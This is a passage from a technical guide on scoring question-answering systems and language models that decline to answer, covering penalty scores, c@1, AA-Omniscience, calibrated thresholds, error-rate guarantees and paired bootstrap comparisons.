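A system therefore beats an assistant that always declines only if its precision is above t. B's precision is 0.80, so its score falls below zero when the penalty is above 4. B's current answering threshold is too low for a penalty of 9, but its developers could raise it so that B answers less often and more accurately. A penalty score depends on the threshold as well as the system.

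### c@1, a score without a stated penalty

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, object that any fixed penalty is arbitrary. They take the average score with a penalty of 1 and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. For n questions, it becomes:

(correct + 0.5 × declined) / n

Each refusal earns half a point, however good or bad the system's answers are. Peñas and Rodrigo see no reason for a half, or for any other constant, so they replace it with the system's own accuracy:

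c@1 = (correct + declined × correct/n) / n

A declines nothing, so its c@1 is its accuracy, 0.42. B's is (40 + 50 × 0.40)/100, or 0.60.

They also considered other values for a refusal. A value of 0 gives plain accuracy, and a value of 1 gives full marks to a system that never answers. If each refusal is worth the system's precision on the questions it answered, the whole score equals that precision and ignores how many questions the system answered. Using the error rate on answered questions is worse, because a system could answer one question wrongly, decline the rest and score almost 1.

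They tried c@1 on 44 runs from the 2009 Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), a European series of tests similar to TREC. The questions were about European legislation, and systems could decline to answer. Here are four of the runs, with the score at a penalty of 1 added.

| Run | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | c@1 | Average score, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icia091ro | 237 | 156 | 107 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
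| uaic092ro | 236 | 264 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| loga092de | 187 | 230 | 83 | 0.37 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| base092de | 189 | 311 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.24 |

The run base092de has slightly higher accuracy than loga092de but gave 81 more wrong answers, and c@1 ranks loga092de first. However, a reader can't tell from loga092de's c@1 of 0.44 that 55% of its answers were wrong, or that it would have scored better by declining every question if each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1.

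CLEF made c@1 its main measure for this task. The guidelines for ResPubliQA 2010, the following year's test, let systems return "NOA" instead of an answer and warned participants not to confuse it with NIL. A system could also submit the answer it was withholding. The organisers then scored the run twice, once with the refusals and once with the withheld answers in their place, to measure how much the system gained by declining.

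c@1 still contains a price for wrong answers, which we can find by working out when one more answer raises the score. Suppose a system has to decide about one last question, and "declined" includes that question.

1. If it declines, c@1 is correct × (n + declined)/n².
2. If it answers, the number declined falls by one and the expected number correct rises by p, so c@1 is (correct + p) × (n + declined − 1)/n² on average.
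3. The second is larger when:

p > correct/(n + declined − 1)

For B, this is 40/149, or 0.27, which corresponds to a penalty of only 0.37. A weaker system with 10 correct answers and 50 refusals would gain by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeded 0.07. For a stronger system with 80 correct answers and 10 refusals, the threshold is 0.73. The weakest systems therefore have the most to gain from guessing, although a wrong medicine dose is just as dangerous whichever system gives it. The break-even point for RR′, the ranking metric with an imaginary item at the end of the list, also fails to account for harm.

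c@1 also assumes that every question has an answer. The CLEF test of 2010 had no unanswerable questions, whereas 26 of B's 50 refusals were to questions that no system could have answered correctly.

A penalty score separates systems about as reliably as c@1 does. Peñas and Rodrigo compared pairs of CLEF runs on random sets of 250 questions and counted how often the difference was large enough to trust. It was in 58.4% of comparisons with c@1, 59.3% with a penalty of 1 and 55.0% with accuracy. A team that can agree on a penalty therefore has little reason to use c@1.

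### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models deduct nothing for a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. The first part of their paper concerns early training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

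The second part is about why later training doesn't remove these errors. Right-or-wrong grading measures accuracy, which a model can sometimes raise by guessing but never by declining to answer. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to keep models that guess and the methods that produce them.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

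Their remedy is to put the scoring rule in the question. An added instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. They suggest values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for t. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

They argue for stating the rule instead of just applying it during scoring. If the penalty is hidden, a model that declines often will score best when the penalty is high and one that rarely declines will score best when it is low, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. A single model can be best at every stated penalty by adjusting how often it declines. They also want the rule added to the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for made-up answers has little influence when nine others reward guessing.

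### Four models with the penalty stated

The 2026 version of the paper, published in *Nature*, tests the proposal on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Grades like these are enough to compute a penalty score, but developers often report only the share correct, which treats "not attempted" as wrong.

Two OpenAI models show how much that leaves out. The last two columns follow from the published shares.

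| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Precision | Score per 100, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% | −5 |

These models are a real example of A and B. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher at any penalty above 0.08. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% of the questions and o4-mini on 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini was less accurate in the first test because it declined more often.

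In their main experiment, they gave four larger models a simple self-check. Each model answers the question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with self-check | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 1, stated, with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
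| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The self-check lowers every model's accuracy but raises every model's score when the penalty for wrong answers is 1, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. Claude is well behind GPT-5 and Grok on accuracy but narrowly ahead of both when the unstated penalty is 1.

The experiment gives stronger evidence for penalizing wrong answers than for stating the penalty in the question. When the penalty was 1 but the question didn't state it, the self-check raised all four scores, to between 0.14 and 0.52. Stating the penalty added only another 0.02 to 0.05 with the self-check, but more without it, especially for Grok. Kalai and colleagues also report that the self-check improves accuracy when the question states that there is no penalty, but in that condition they used a different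 method, which picks the better of the two answers instead of declining.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the self-check, even though the question stated the penalty. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to match the score they would have got by never answering.

### Objections to stating the penalty

Real users rarely tell an assistant how sure it must be. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is an advantage of tests that don't state the penalty. Their results show that stating it matters, since GPT-5 scores 0.18 when it is told the penalty and 0.05 when it isn't. A good score on a test that states the penalty is evidence that a model can adjust its caution, but not that it will be cautious by default. This limitation matters less to a company building an assistant, because it can put the penalty in the instructions that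 accompany every question or apply a threshold to a separate confidence score.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer. Even better models will therefore sometimes need to decline. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

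A third suggestion is to measure calibration. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, already reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was always wrong would have no calibration error if it always gave its confidence as 0%. A model that was always right but also gave 0% every time would have the worst possible calibration error.

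Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined misses some differences in quality. A biography with one wrong date is better than one that is entirely invented, and "probably 1912, but check" is better than "1912" with no caveat. The three categories suit assistants that give one short answer. For longer replies, the evaluator would have to score each claim separately or decide how many errors make the whole reply wrong.

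### AA-Omniscience

The best-known current score with a penalty is the index of AA-Omniscience, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built for the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics of economic importance. The index has a penalty of 1:

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

It therefore runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines everything scores 0. A and B would score −16 and 30.

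According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models had a positive score in November 2025. The other 36 would have scored at least as high by declining every question. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Just before Gemini's release, Artificial Analysis (2025) had reported that Grok 4 was the most accurate model, but that Anthropic's Claude ranked first on the index because it gave fewer wrong answers.

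The order of two models can still depend on the metric. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3 Pro Preview first on accuracy with 56%, one point above its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but the newer model scored higher on the index. Since it gave slightly fewer correct answers, it must have given fewer wrong ones too.

By August 2026, the same model led on both accuracy and the index. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 first, with an accuracy of 65% and an index of 43, and Claude Opus 5 second, with 61% and 37. Accuracy minus the index gives the share of wrong answers, about 22% for Fable 5 and 24% for Opus 5. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would have scored about −1 and −11. The best models had improved greatly in nine months, but a company that wanted at least 75% confidence in each answer would still have needed to make them decline more often.

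Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. It would be 100% for A and 17% for B. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get close to zero by declining nearly every question, so on its own this rate is no better than precision for ranking models.

By September 2026, Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of language models based on ten tests. Developers compete on that ranking, so this is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Other organisations are adopting the idea too. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives a "net score", which also subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

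### Testing one model against its own threshold

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues used a penalty score to compare ways of making one model decline to answer. They asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 500 web search questions from Natural Questions. The model had no documents to search. With t as the required confidence, a correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and declining scored 0. They set t to 0.65 and 0.85, which is equivalent to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7 points when a correct answer earns 1 point.

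They tried three main approaches:

- telling the model the required confidence and letting it decide;
- asking the model whether its own answer was true, and converting its response into a probability using 500 other questions;
- training a separate selector on 8,000 examples of the model's right and wrong answers.

| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Errors among answers, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, Natural Questions |
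|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the required confidence | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always decline | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

The selector answered more trivia questions than the self-rating, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the improvement came entirely from better decisions about which ones to show. The difference was largest at the stricter setting, where the self-rating let through only 2 answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered about a fifth of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong.

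On Natural Questions, no method scored better than declining every question. Terven and colleagues had fitted the selector's probabilities to trivia questions and did not adjust them. At a required confidence of 0.65, only 54% of the selector's answers were right. The selector separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the self-rating did (AUROC 0.787 against 0.648), but its threshold let through too many wrong ones, which AUROC alone would not have shown.

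Marking mistakes also distort the score more when wrong answers are penalised. At a required confidence of 0.85, marking a correct answer as wrong changes its score from 0.15 to −0.85, which cancels the points from nearly seven other correct answers. Terven and colleagues automatically marked answers by exact match against a list. A person then reviewed 150 replies and found that 40 counted as errors were correct. The sample was not random, so this isn't an overall error rate. Correcting them raised the selector's score on Natural Questions from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering did more good than harm.

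They also tried training the model to decline by rewarding it with the same score. The differences between training versions varied too much from run to run to be conclusive. One difficulty is that this training compares several replies to the same question. If the model answers every time, the penalty setting lowers every reply's reward by the same amount, so the comparison gives the model no reason to decline.

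In an earlier round of experiments, they trained two versions of Qwen3-14B. One received 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, while the other was also penalized for wrong answers. On new trivia questions, scored with the penalty, the first averaged −0.133 and the second 0.034. This gives some direct support to Kalai and colleagues' argument about right-or-wrong grading, though the second version had an advantage because its training used the same kind of score as the test.

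### Who should set the penalty

Kalai and colleagues accept a somewhat arbitrary penalty in public tests, as long as the question states it, because they consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm. Harm depends on the question, the product and the users. For example, an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone, but an invented meaning for an acronym is usually harmless.

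A company choosing an assistant for one purpose can calculate the penalty from staff time. Suppose a declined question goes to a member of staff, who spends 5 minutes on it. A correct answer saves those 5 minutes. A wrong answer leads to a complaint that takes 25 minutes to sort out, 20 more than declining. The penalty is 20/5, or 4, so the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.80. B's 40 correct answers save 200 minutes and its 10 wrong ones add 200, so at its current threshold B saves no staff time overall.

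This calculation leaves out the customer, who may miss a deadline or lose money because of a wrong answer. A company that counts only its own costs will set the penalty too low, so whoever represents the users should help set it. The penalty can also differ between subjects, such as 1 for opening hours and 20 for refund rules, with the points then added up. The team should fix the numbers before seeing any results, for the same reason it should choose a coverage in advance.

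If the team can't agree on a penalty for wrong answers, it can work out the penalty at which two systems tie. For A and B this is 0.04, and hardly anyone would argue for a lower penalty, so the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If two systems tied at a penalty of 3, the team would have to settle the disagreement before choosing.

### Whether a correct refusal should earn a point

The scores so far give 0 every time an assistant declines to answer. Some tests, such as SQuAD 2.0, give 1 for declining a question that has no answer, because that is the best possible reply. At a penalty of 1, this rule would raise B's score from 30 to 56 and leave A's at −16. It would also give points to an assistant that declined every question, as SQuAD 2.0 does.

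The extra point also changes when a system should answer. With a as the probability that the source contains an answer, declining now scores 1 − a on average, and answering is better when:

p > (L + 1 − a)/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.50 if an answer certainly exists and 0.65 if the probability is 0.7.

When systems are compared on the same test, giving a point for declining an unanswerable question has the same effect as raising the penalty for answering it from L to L + 1. Either way, the gap between declining and answering wrongly is L + 1, so the differences between systems' scores are the same. A team that considers invented answers to unanswerable questions especially harmful should explicitly deduct L + 1 for them and give 0 for declining. The baseline, an assistant that always declines, then scores zero whatever the mix of questions.

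A NIL response is different, because it can be right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The test lists "I don't know" as the correct answer, because the text doesn't settle the matter. A reply like this should earn a full point, as should a correct NIL, but a false NIL should then lose L points like any other wrong answer.

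If B worded all 50 of its refusals as NIL, 24 of them would be false. Under this rule, its score would then rise from 30 to 32 at a penalty of 1, but fall from 10 to −36 at a penalty of 3.

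## Setting the threshold and comparing two systems

A threshold usually performs better on the questions a team used to choose it than on new ones, because the team picked the value that happened to suit those questions. A fair test needs questions that the team didn't use to choose the threshold. Comparing two systems also requires care, because a difference between them may come from luck or from one system declining to answer more often.

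### Tune, freeze, then test

1. Split the labelled questions at random into a tuning set and a test set. Keep questions about the same page or from the same customer together.
2. Run the system on the tuning set with its threshold off, saving every answer and confidence score.
3. Choose the threshold by a rule fixed in advance, such as a coverage, a required precision or the best score at a stated penalty.
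4. Freeze the threshold, the model, the search system and the instructions.
5. Run the system once on the test set, and report the five outcome counts and the coverage it reached.

A team that changes the threshold after seeing the test results has used its test set for tuning and needs a new test set. Training a confidence score also requires separate questions. Terven and colleagues used separate sets of trivia questions to train their selector, check it during development, turn its scores into probabilities and test it.

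A threshold usually gives about the same coverage on new questions of the same kind. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a study of models that can abandon an answer partway through, repeatedly split its test questions in half, set a threshold on one half and applied it to the other. The share of refusals missed its target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. Precision on new questions is harder to predict, because it depends only on the answered questions, and a strict threshold leaves few errors to count.

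### Guaranteeing an error rate

Suppose a company wants at most 20% of answers to be wrong, and the true error rate at some threshold is 25%. In a sample of 20 answers, there is a 41% chance of seeing four errors or fewer, which would make the threshold appear to meet the limit. A team that tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes has many chances to accept a threshold that doesn't meet it.

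*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which a published rule of this kind exceeds its error target, even though the tuning and future questions come from the same source. The error rate is hard to control because lowering the threshold can raise or lower it, depending on whether the next answer let through is wrong or right. *Conformal risk control*, a well-known way to keep an average loss below a limit, assumes a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, so it doesn't directly cover the error rate among given answers.

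An older method does. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the user choose a maximum error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. If k of the m answers above a threshold are wrong, the method calculates an upper bound b on the true error rate by solving:

C(m,0)(1 − b)ᵐ + C(m,1)b(1 − b)ᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(m,k)bᵏ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ᵏ = δ

Here C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. A threshold passes if b is no higher than the chosen maximum.

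With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. At a δ of 0.05, a team needs 59 correct answers out of 59 to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, and 299 out of 299 to guarantee at most 1%. B gave 10 wrong answers out of 50, so its bound is about 0.32. If it had given 100 wrong answers out of 500, the bound would be 0.23.

These figures hold for one threshold chosen in advance. To search among several, the team has to divide δ by the number it tries, which raises each bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit this increase by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds, so a search over 5,000 examples tries only about 13 thresholds. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with δ set to 0.001, using half of the held-out images to choose the threshold and the other half to check it.

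| Maximum error rate | Error rate, tuning half | Error rate, test half | Coverage, test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.54% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The guarantee assumes that the tuning examples and all future ones are independent draws from the same source. It also covers only what the team has labelled as an error, so any labelling mistakes affect it too.

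In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same bound to a language model. They had GPT-5 mini answer questions from PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, many about obscure subjects, and state its confidence in each answer. They fixed 101 possible thresholds in advance, used a fifth of the questions for tuning and set the total δ to 0.05.

| Maximum error rate | Coverage, test questions | Error rate, test questions |
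|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | none |
| 20% | 16% | 14% |
| 30% | 43% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 34% |

Every error rate is well below its limit, so the model declined more questions than it needed to. At 10%, no threshold passed, so the model had to decline every question.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most permissive, can recover some of this coverage. Each test can use the full δ instead of a share of it because testing stops at the first failure, so an unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes by chance. Zong and colleagues tried a version with ten starting points, dividing δ by ten. With one set of instructions, coverage at the 20% limit rose from 19.7% to 23.2%. With the instructions used for the table above, this version found no safe threshold at that limit.

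### When the questions change

Any guarantee holds only for the kinds of questions the tuning set covers. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) showed this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* with BERT, an early language model, trained to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. Answers it gave a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on questions from other sources. A threshold tuned on SQuAD would therefore let through far too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

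Mixing the two kinds of questions caused most of the loss. When all the questions were of one kind, the model's own probability ordered the answers nearly as well as a trained predictor of errors. On an even mixture, using this probability to decide when to answer let the model answer 48% of the questions at 80% precision. A predictor trained on SQuAD and a third data set, with no examples of the unfamiliar questions in the test, raised this to 56%. Perfect ordering of the same answers would have allowed 75%.

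Kamath and colleagues also tried both confidence scores on SQuAD 2.0, which has misleading unanswerable questions. Even with the best threshold, they got only 53% and 54%, against 49% for always giving the more common verdict. A score that works on unfamiliar text may be almost useless for near-misses like these, so the tuning set needs both kinds of question.

Newer models have the same problem. Terven and colleagues fitted a model's self-rating to trivia questions. At a threshold of 0.65, the model answered 40% of new trivia questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. It answered only 21% of web search questions, yet 63.2% of those answers were wrong.

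*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested guaranteed thresholds on models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to send a customer's message to the right department. The thresholds were meant to keep the error rate at or below 10% with 90% probability. The tests then changed the subject, the mix of categories or the wording of the options. With a score trained to predict errors, partly on two other kinds of changed data, the error rate exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. This is a good result, because a 90% guarantee allows for about 3 failures in 27 even when nothing changes. With the model's highest option probability as the score and the same procedure, the error rate exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 tests.

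Some thresholds do transfer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, and applied them to FactScore, a similar test. Error rates were somewhat worse but stayed broadly near their targets. This may be because the two tests are much more alike than trivia and web searches are.

### Intervals and paired comparisons

B's precision of 0.80 comes from only 50 answers. A *Wilson interval* gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with such a result. For n answers with a precision of p, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

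(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

B's 40 correct answers out of 50 give an interval of 0.67 to 0.89, and A's 42 out of 100 give 0.33 to 0.52, so B's lead is too large to be luck. With 400 correct answers out of 500, B's interval would narrow to between 0.76 and 0.83.

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two similar systems because they don't account for both being tested on the same questions. Suppose a new version, B2, declines five questions that B answered wrongly and otherwise responds identically. Its precision is 40/45, or 0.89, with an interval of 0.77 to 0.95. This overlaps B's interval, even though B2 did at least as well as B on every question.

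A *paired bootstrap* takes this into account:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Score both systems on the same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest form a 95% interval.

With a wrong-answer penalty of 1, B2 scores 0.05 points per question more than B, with a bootstrap interval of about 0.01 to 0.10. The interval slightly overstates the evidence for B2 because the two versions scored differently on only five questions. If each difference had been equally likely to favour either version, all five would have favoured B2 one time in 32.

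The same steps work for precision, as long as the team recounts the answered questions in every draw. If the team is comparing the systems at equal coverage, it also has to match their coverage again in every draw. Voorhees's margin of 0.07 for 500 TREC questions applies to a typical pair of systems, whereas the bootstrap gives a margin for the two systems being compared.

Terven and colleagues compared their trained selector with the model's rating of its own answers, using 10,000 paired draws that varied both the training runs and the questions. They had planned five comparisons, so they used 99% intervals to keep the overall chance of a false finding near 5%. The selector gained an average of 0.018 points per question, with an interval of 0.010 to 0.026.

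Another comparison had a larger gain but weaker evidence. Making the training reward depend on the required confidence raised the score by 0.036 on average, but the interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084. The score rose in two of the three training runs and fell in the third, so a team that trained the model only once could have concluded either that the change helped or that it hurt.

### Models that decline in words

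A language model trained to say "I don't know" has only one coverage, so a fair comparison must set the other system to the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues call this *matched coverage*. They keep as many of the other system's most confident answers as the trained model gave, then compare the two error rates.

They then divide the difference into two parts. Take a starting model with an error rate of r when it answers everything, and a trained version of it with coverage c. Let g be the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. Let d be the share of declined questions that the starting model had got wrong. Then:

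error rate = r/c − g − d(1 − c)/c

Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. The trained version declines 30 questions, 24 of which the starting model got wrong. On the 70 it answers, it corrects 6 of the starting model's errors and introduces 2 new ones. That leaves 40 − 24 − 6 + 2 = 12 errors, an error rate of 17%. If the starting model used a threshold to decline 30 questions, and also withheld 24 wrong answers and 6 right ones, it would have 16 errors left, or 23%. Since the two decline equally well, the difference in error rate comes entirely from better answers.

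Zhang and colleagues found much the same with TruthRL, a method that rewards a model for correct answers, penalises it for wrong ones and scores refusals in between. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the starting model had got an average of 84.3% wrong. When a threshold on the starting model's confidence decided which questions to decline, the figure was 84.6% if confidence was measured by agreement between sampled answers, but only 59.5% if it was measured by token probabilities, which are how likely the model was to write each piece of the answer. TruthRL's advantage was a net gain of 5.1 correct answers per 100 answered.

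They therefore trained the models only for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards. The confidence score came from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The table gives average error rates, with the coverage in each row matched to that of the model trained to decline.

| Training method | Trained to decline | Starting model with threshold | Trained for accuracy, with threshold |
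|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Even the untrained starting model with a threshold did better than R-Tuning and UCPO. The lead of accuracy training with a threshold over TruthRL is less secure. Its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for declining, but that lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. The comparison also left out any question on which at least one method gave an unusable reply.

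Changing the reward for declining barely changed how often the models declined. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the three versions of TruthRL differed in coverage by less than 5 points. A team can add a threshold to a model that already declines in words, but this can only make it answer fewer questions.

### Asking for a guess after each refusal

Matched coverage needs a confidence score for at least one of the systems, but Zong and colleagues use a method that doesn't. The model first answers or declines. If it declines, the evaluator sends a second message asking for its best guess and grades that guess, which a user would never see. Every question then has an answer, so the evaluator can check which answers the model was right to withhold.

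The *error capture rate* is the share of all wrong answers, including wrong guesses, that the model initially declined to give:

error capture rate = wrong guesses after declining / all wrong answers and guesses

A model can reach 1 by declining everything, so Zong and colleagues also report the share of right answers that it gave at the first request. The sum of the two shares minus 1 measures how well the refusals match the model's errors. It is 1 if the model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

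With its threshold off, B gives 58 wrong answers. The threshold withholds 48 of them, so B's error capture rate is 0.83. The threshold also keeps 40 of B's 42 right answers, or 0.95, so B's refusals score 0.78. If A declined half of its questions, both shares would be about 0.5 and its refusals would score 0.

I-CALM is a set of instructions for improving a model's refusals without training it. They ask for a confidence level, list the points for each outcome (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining) and give five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. These are some of the results on PopQA.

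| Model and method | Coverage | Wrong among answers | Error capture rate | Right answers kept | Aim of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini, threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 0.2% | 12.1% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
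| Llama 3 8B, threshold on stated confidence | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The simple instruction gives both models their lowest error rates, but only because they decline so often. Llama declined almost every question, and GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM targets refusals 28.7% better on average than the best alternative at the same coverage. The results vary widely by model, with a gain of 78% for Llama, a gain of 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, for which an ordinary threshold on stated confidence worked better.

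A system can also raise its error capture rate but lose too many right answers. On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of questions, adding the five principles raised GPT-4o mini's error capture rate from 0.35 to 0.45 but lowered the share of right answers it kept from 0.83 to 0.67, so its refusals became worse at separating wrong answers from right ones.

The announced points didn't work like a threshold. A model that followed them exactly would answer when its chance of being right was above 70%. With a 100-point penalty for wrong answers, it would need to be more than 99% sure. Yet when Zong and colleagues set that penalty, in a version without the five principles, GPT-5 mini's error capture rate barely changed, from 0.481 to 0.474. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 increased it to 0.776. A team that needs a particular coverage should put a numerical threshold on the confidence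 score.

The forced guess isn't always the answer the model would have given if it had never been allowed to decline, since the second request may prompt a more careless reply. Zong and colleagues also used only questions with known answers. If a test includes unanswerable questions, every guess on them counts as wrong, so the evaluator should calculate the error capture rate separately for the answerable ones.

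### How confidence scores and graders affect the result

The source of the confidence score determines which comparisons are possible. Zong and colleagues could calculate token probabilities only for Llama, because they weren't available for the other two models. Stated confidence is available from any model that can follow instructions, but it often comes in round numbers, so many answers tie. Agreement between samples also produces many ties, and it multiplies the compute needed; Zhang and colleagues generated ten extra answers per question. A probe takes little compute to run but needs access to the model's internals and a set of marked answers.

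A new model version needs a new threshold even if it is more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for accuracy, scores taken directly from the model often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted to the new version held up better.

Automatic graders can confuse refusals with answers. If a grader marked 5 of B's 50 refusals as wrong answers, B's measured precision would fall from 0.80 to 40/55, or 0.73. Zhang and colleagues compared their grader, a language model, with human judgements on 300 replies. The two differed on 27 replies, but 25 of these were correct replies that the grader did not mark as correct, and in only one did it confuse a wrong answer with a refusal. Four other graders matched human judgements more often, but they marked between 8 and 21 incorrect replies or refusals as correct, compared with one for the chosen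 grader.

The grader's instructions also matter. Zhang and colleagues tell their grader to count a reply that calls the question unanswerable as an abstention so, like the judge in *AbstentionBench*, it can't pick out false NILs. A fixed format for refusals avoids much of the confusion. Terven and colleagues required a refusal to be exactly "IDK", and a human reviewer agreed with all 24 refusals in their sample. If replies are free text, a person should check some from each of the grader's categories.

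### Checks after release

Coverage is the easiest number to watch, because it needs no marking. If B receives 1,000 questions a week and nothing has changed, its coverage should be between 47% and 53% in about 19 weeks out of 20. A fall outside that range may mean that more questions are unanswerable. If B's error rates for each kind of question stay the same, rearranging the coverage formula used earlier for reweighting gives the new unanswerable share:

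u = (0.657 − coverage) / 0.524

Coverage of 42% would imply that about 45% of questions are now unanswerable, up from 30%. But a broken search system would also lower coverage, so somebody has to read a sample of questions to tell which happened.

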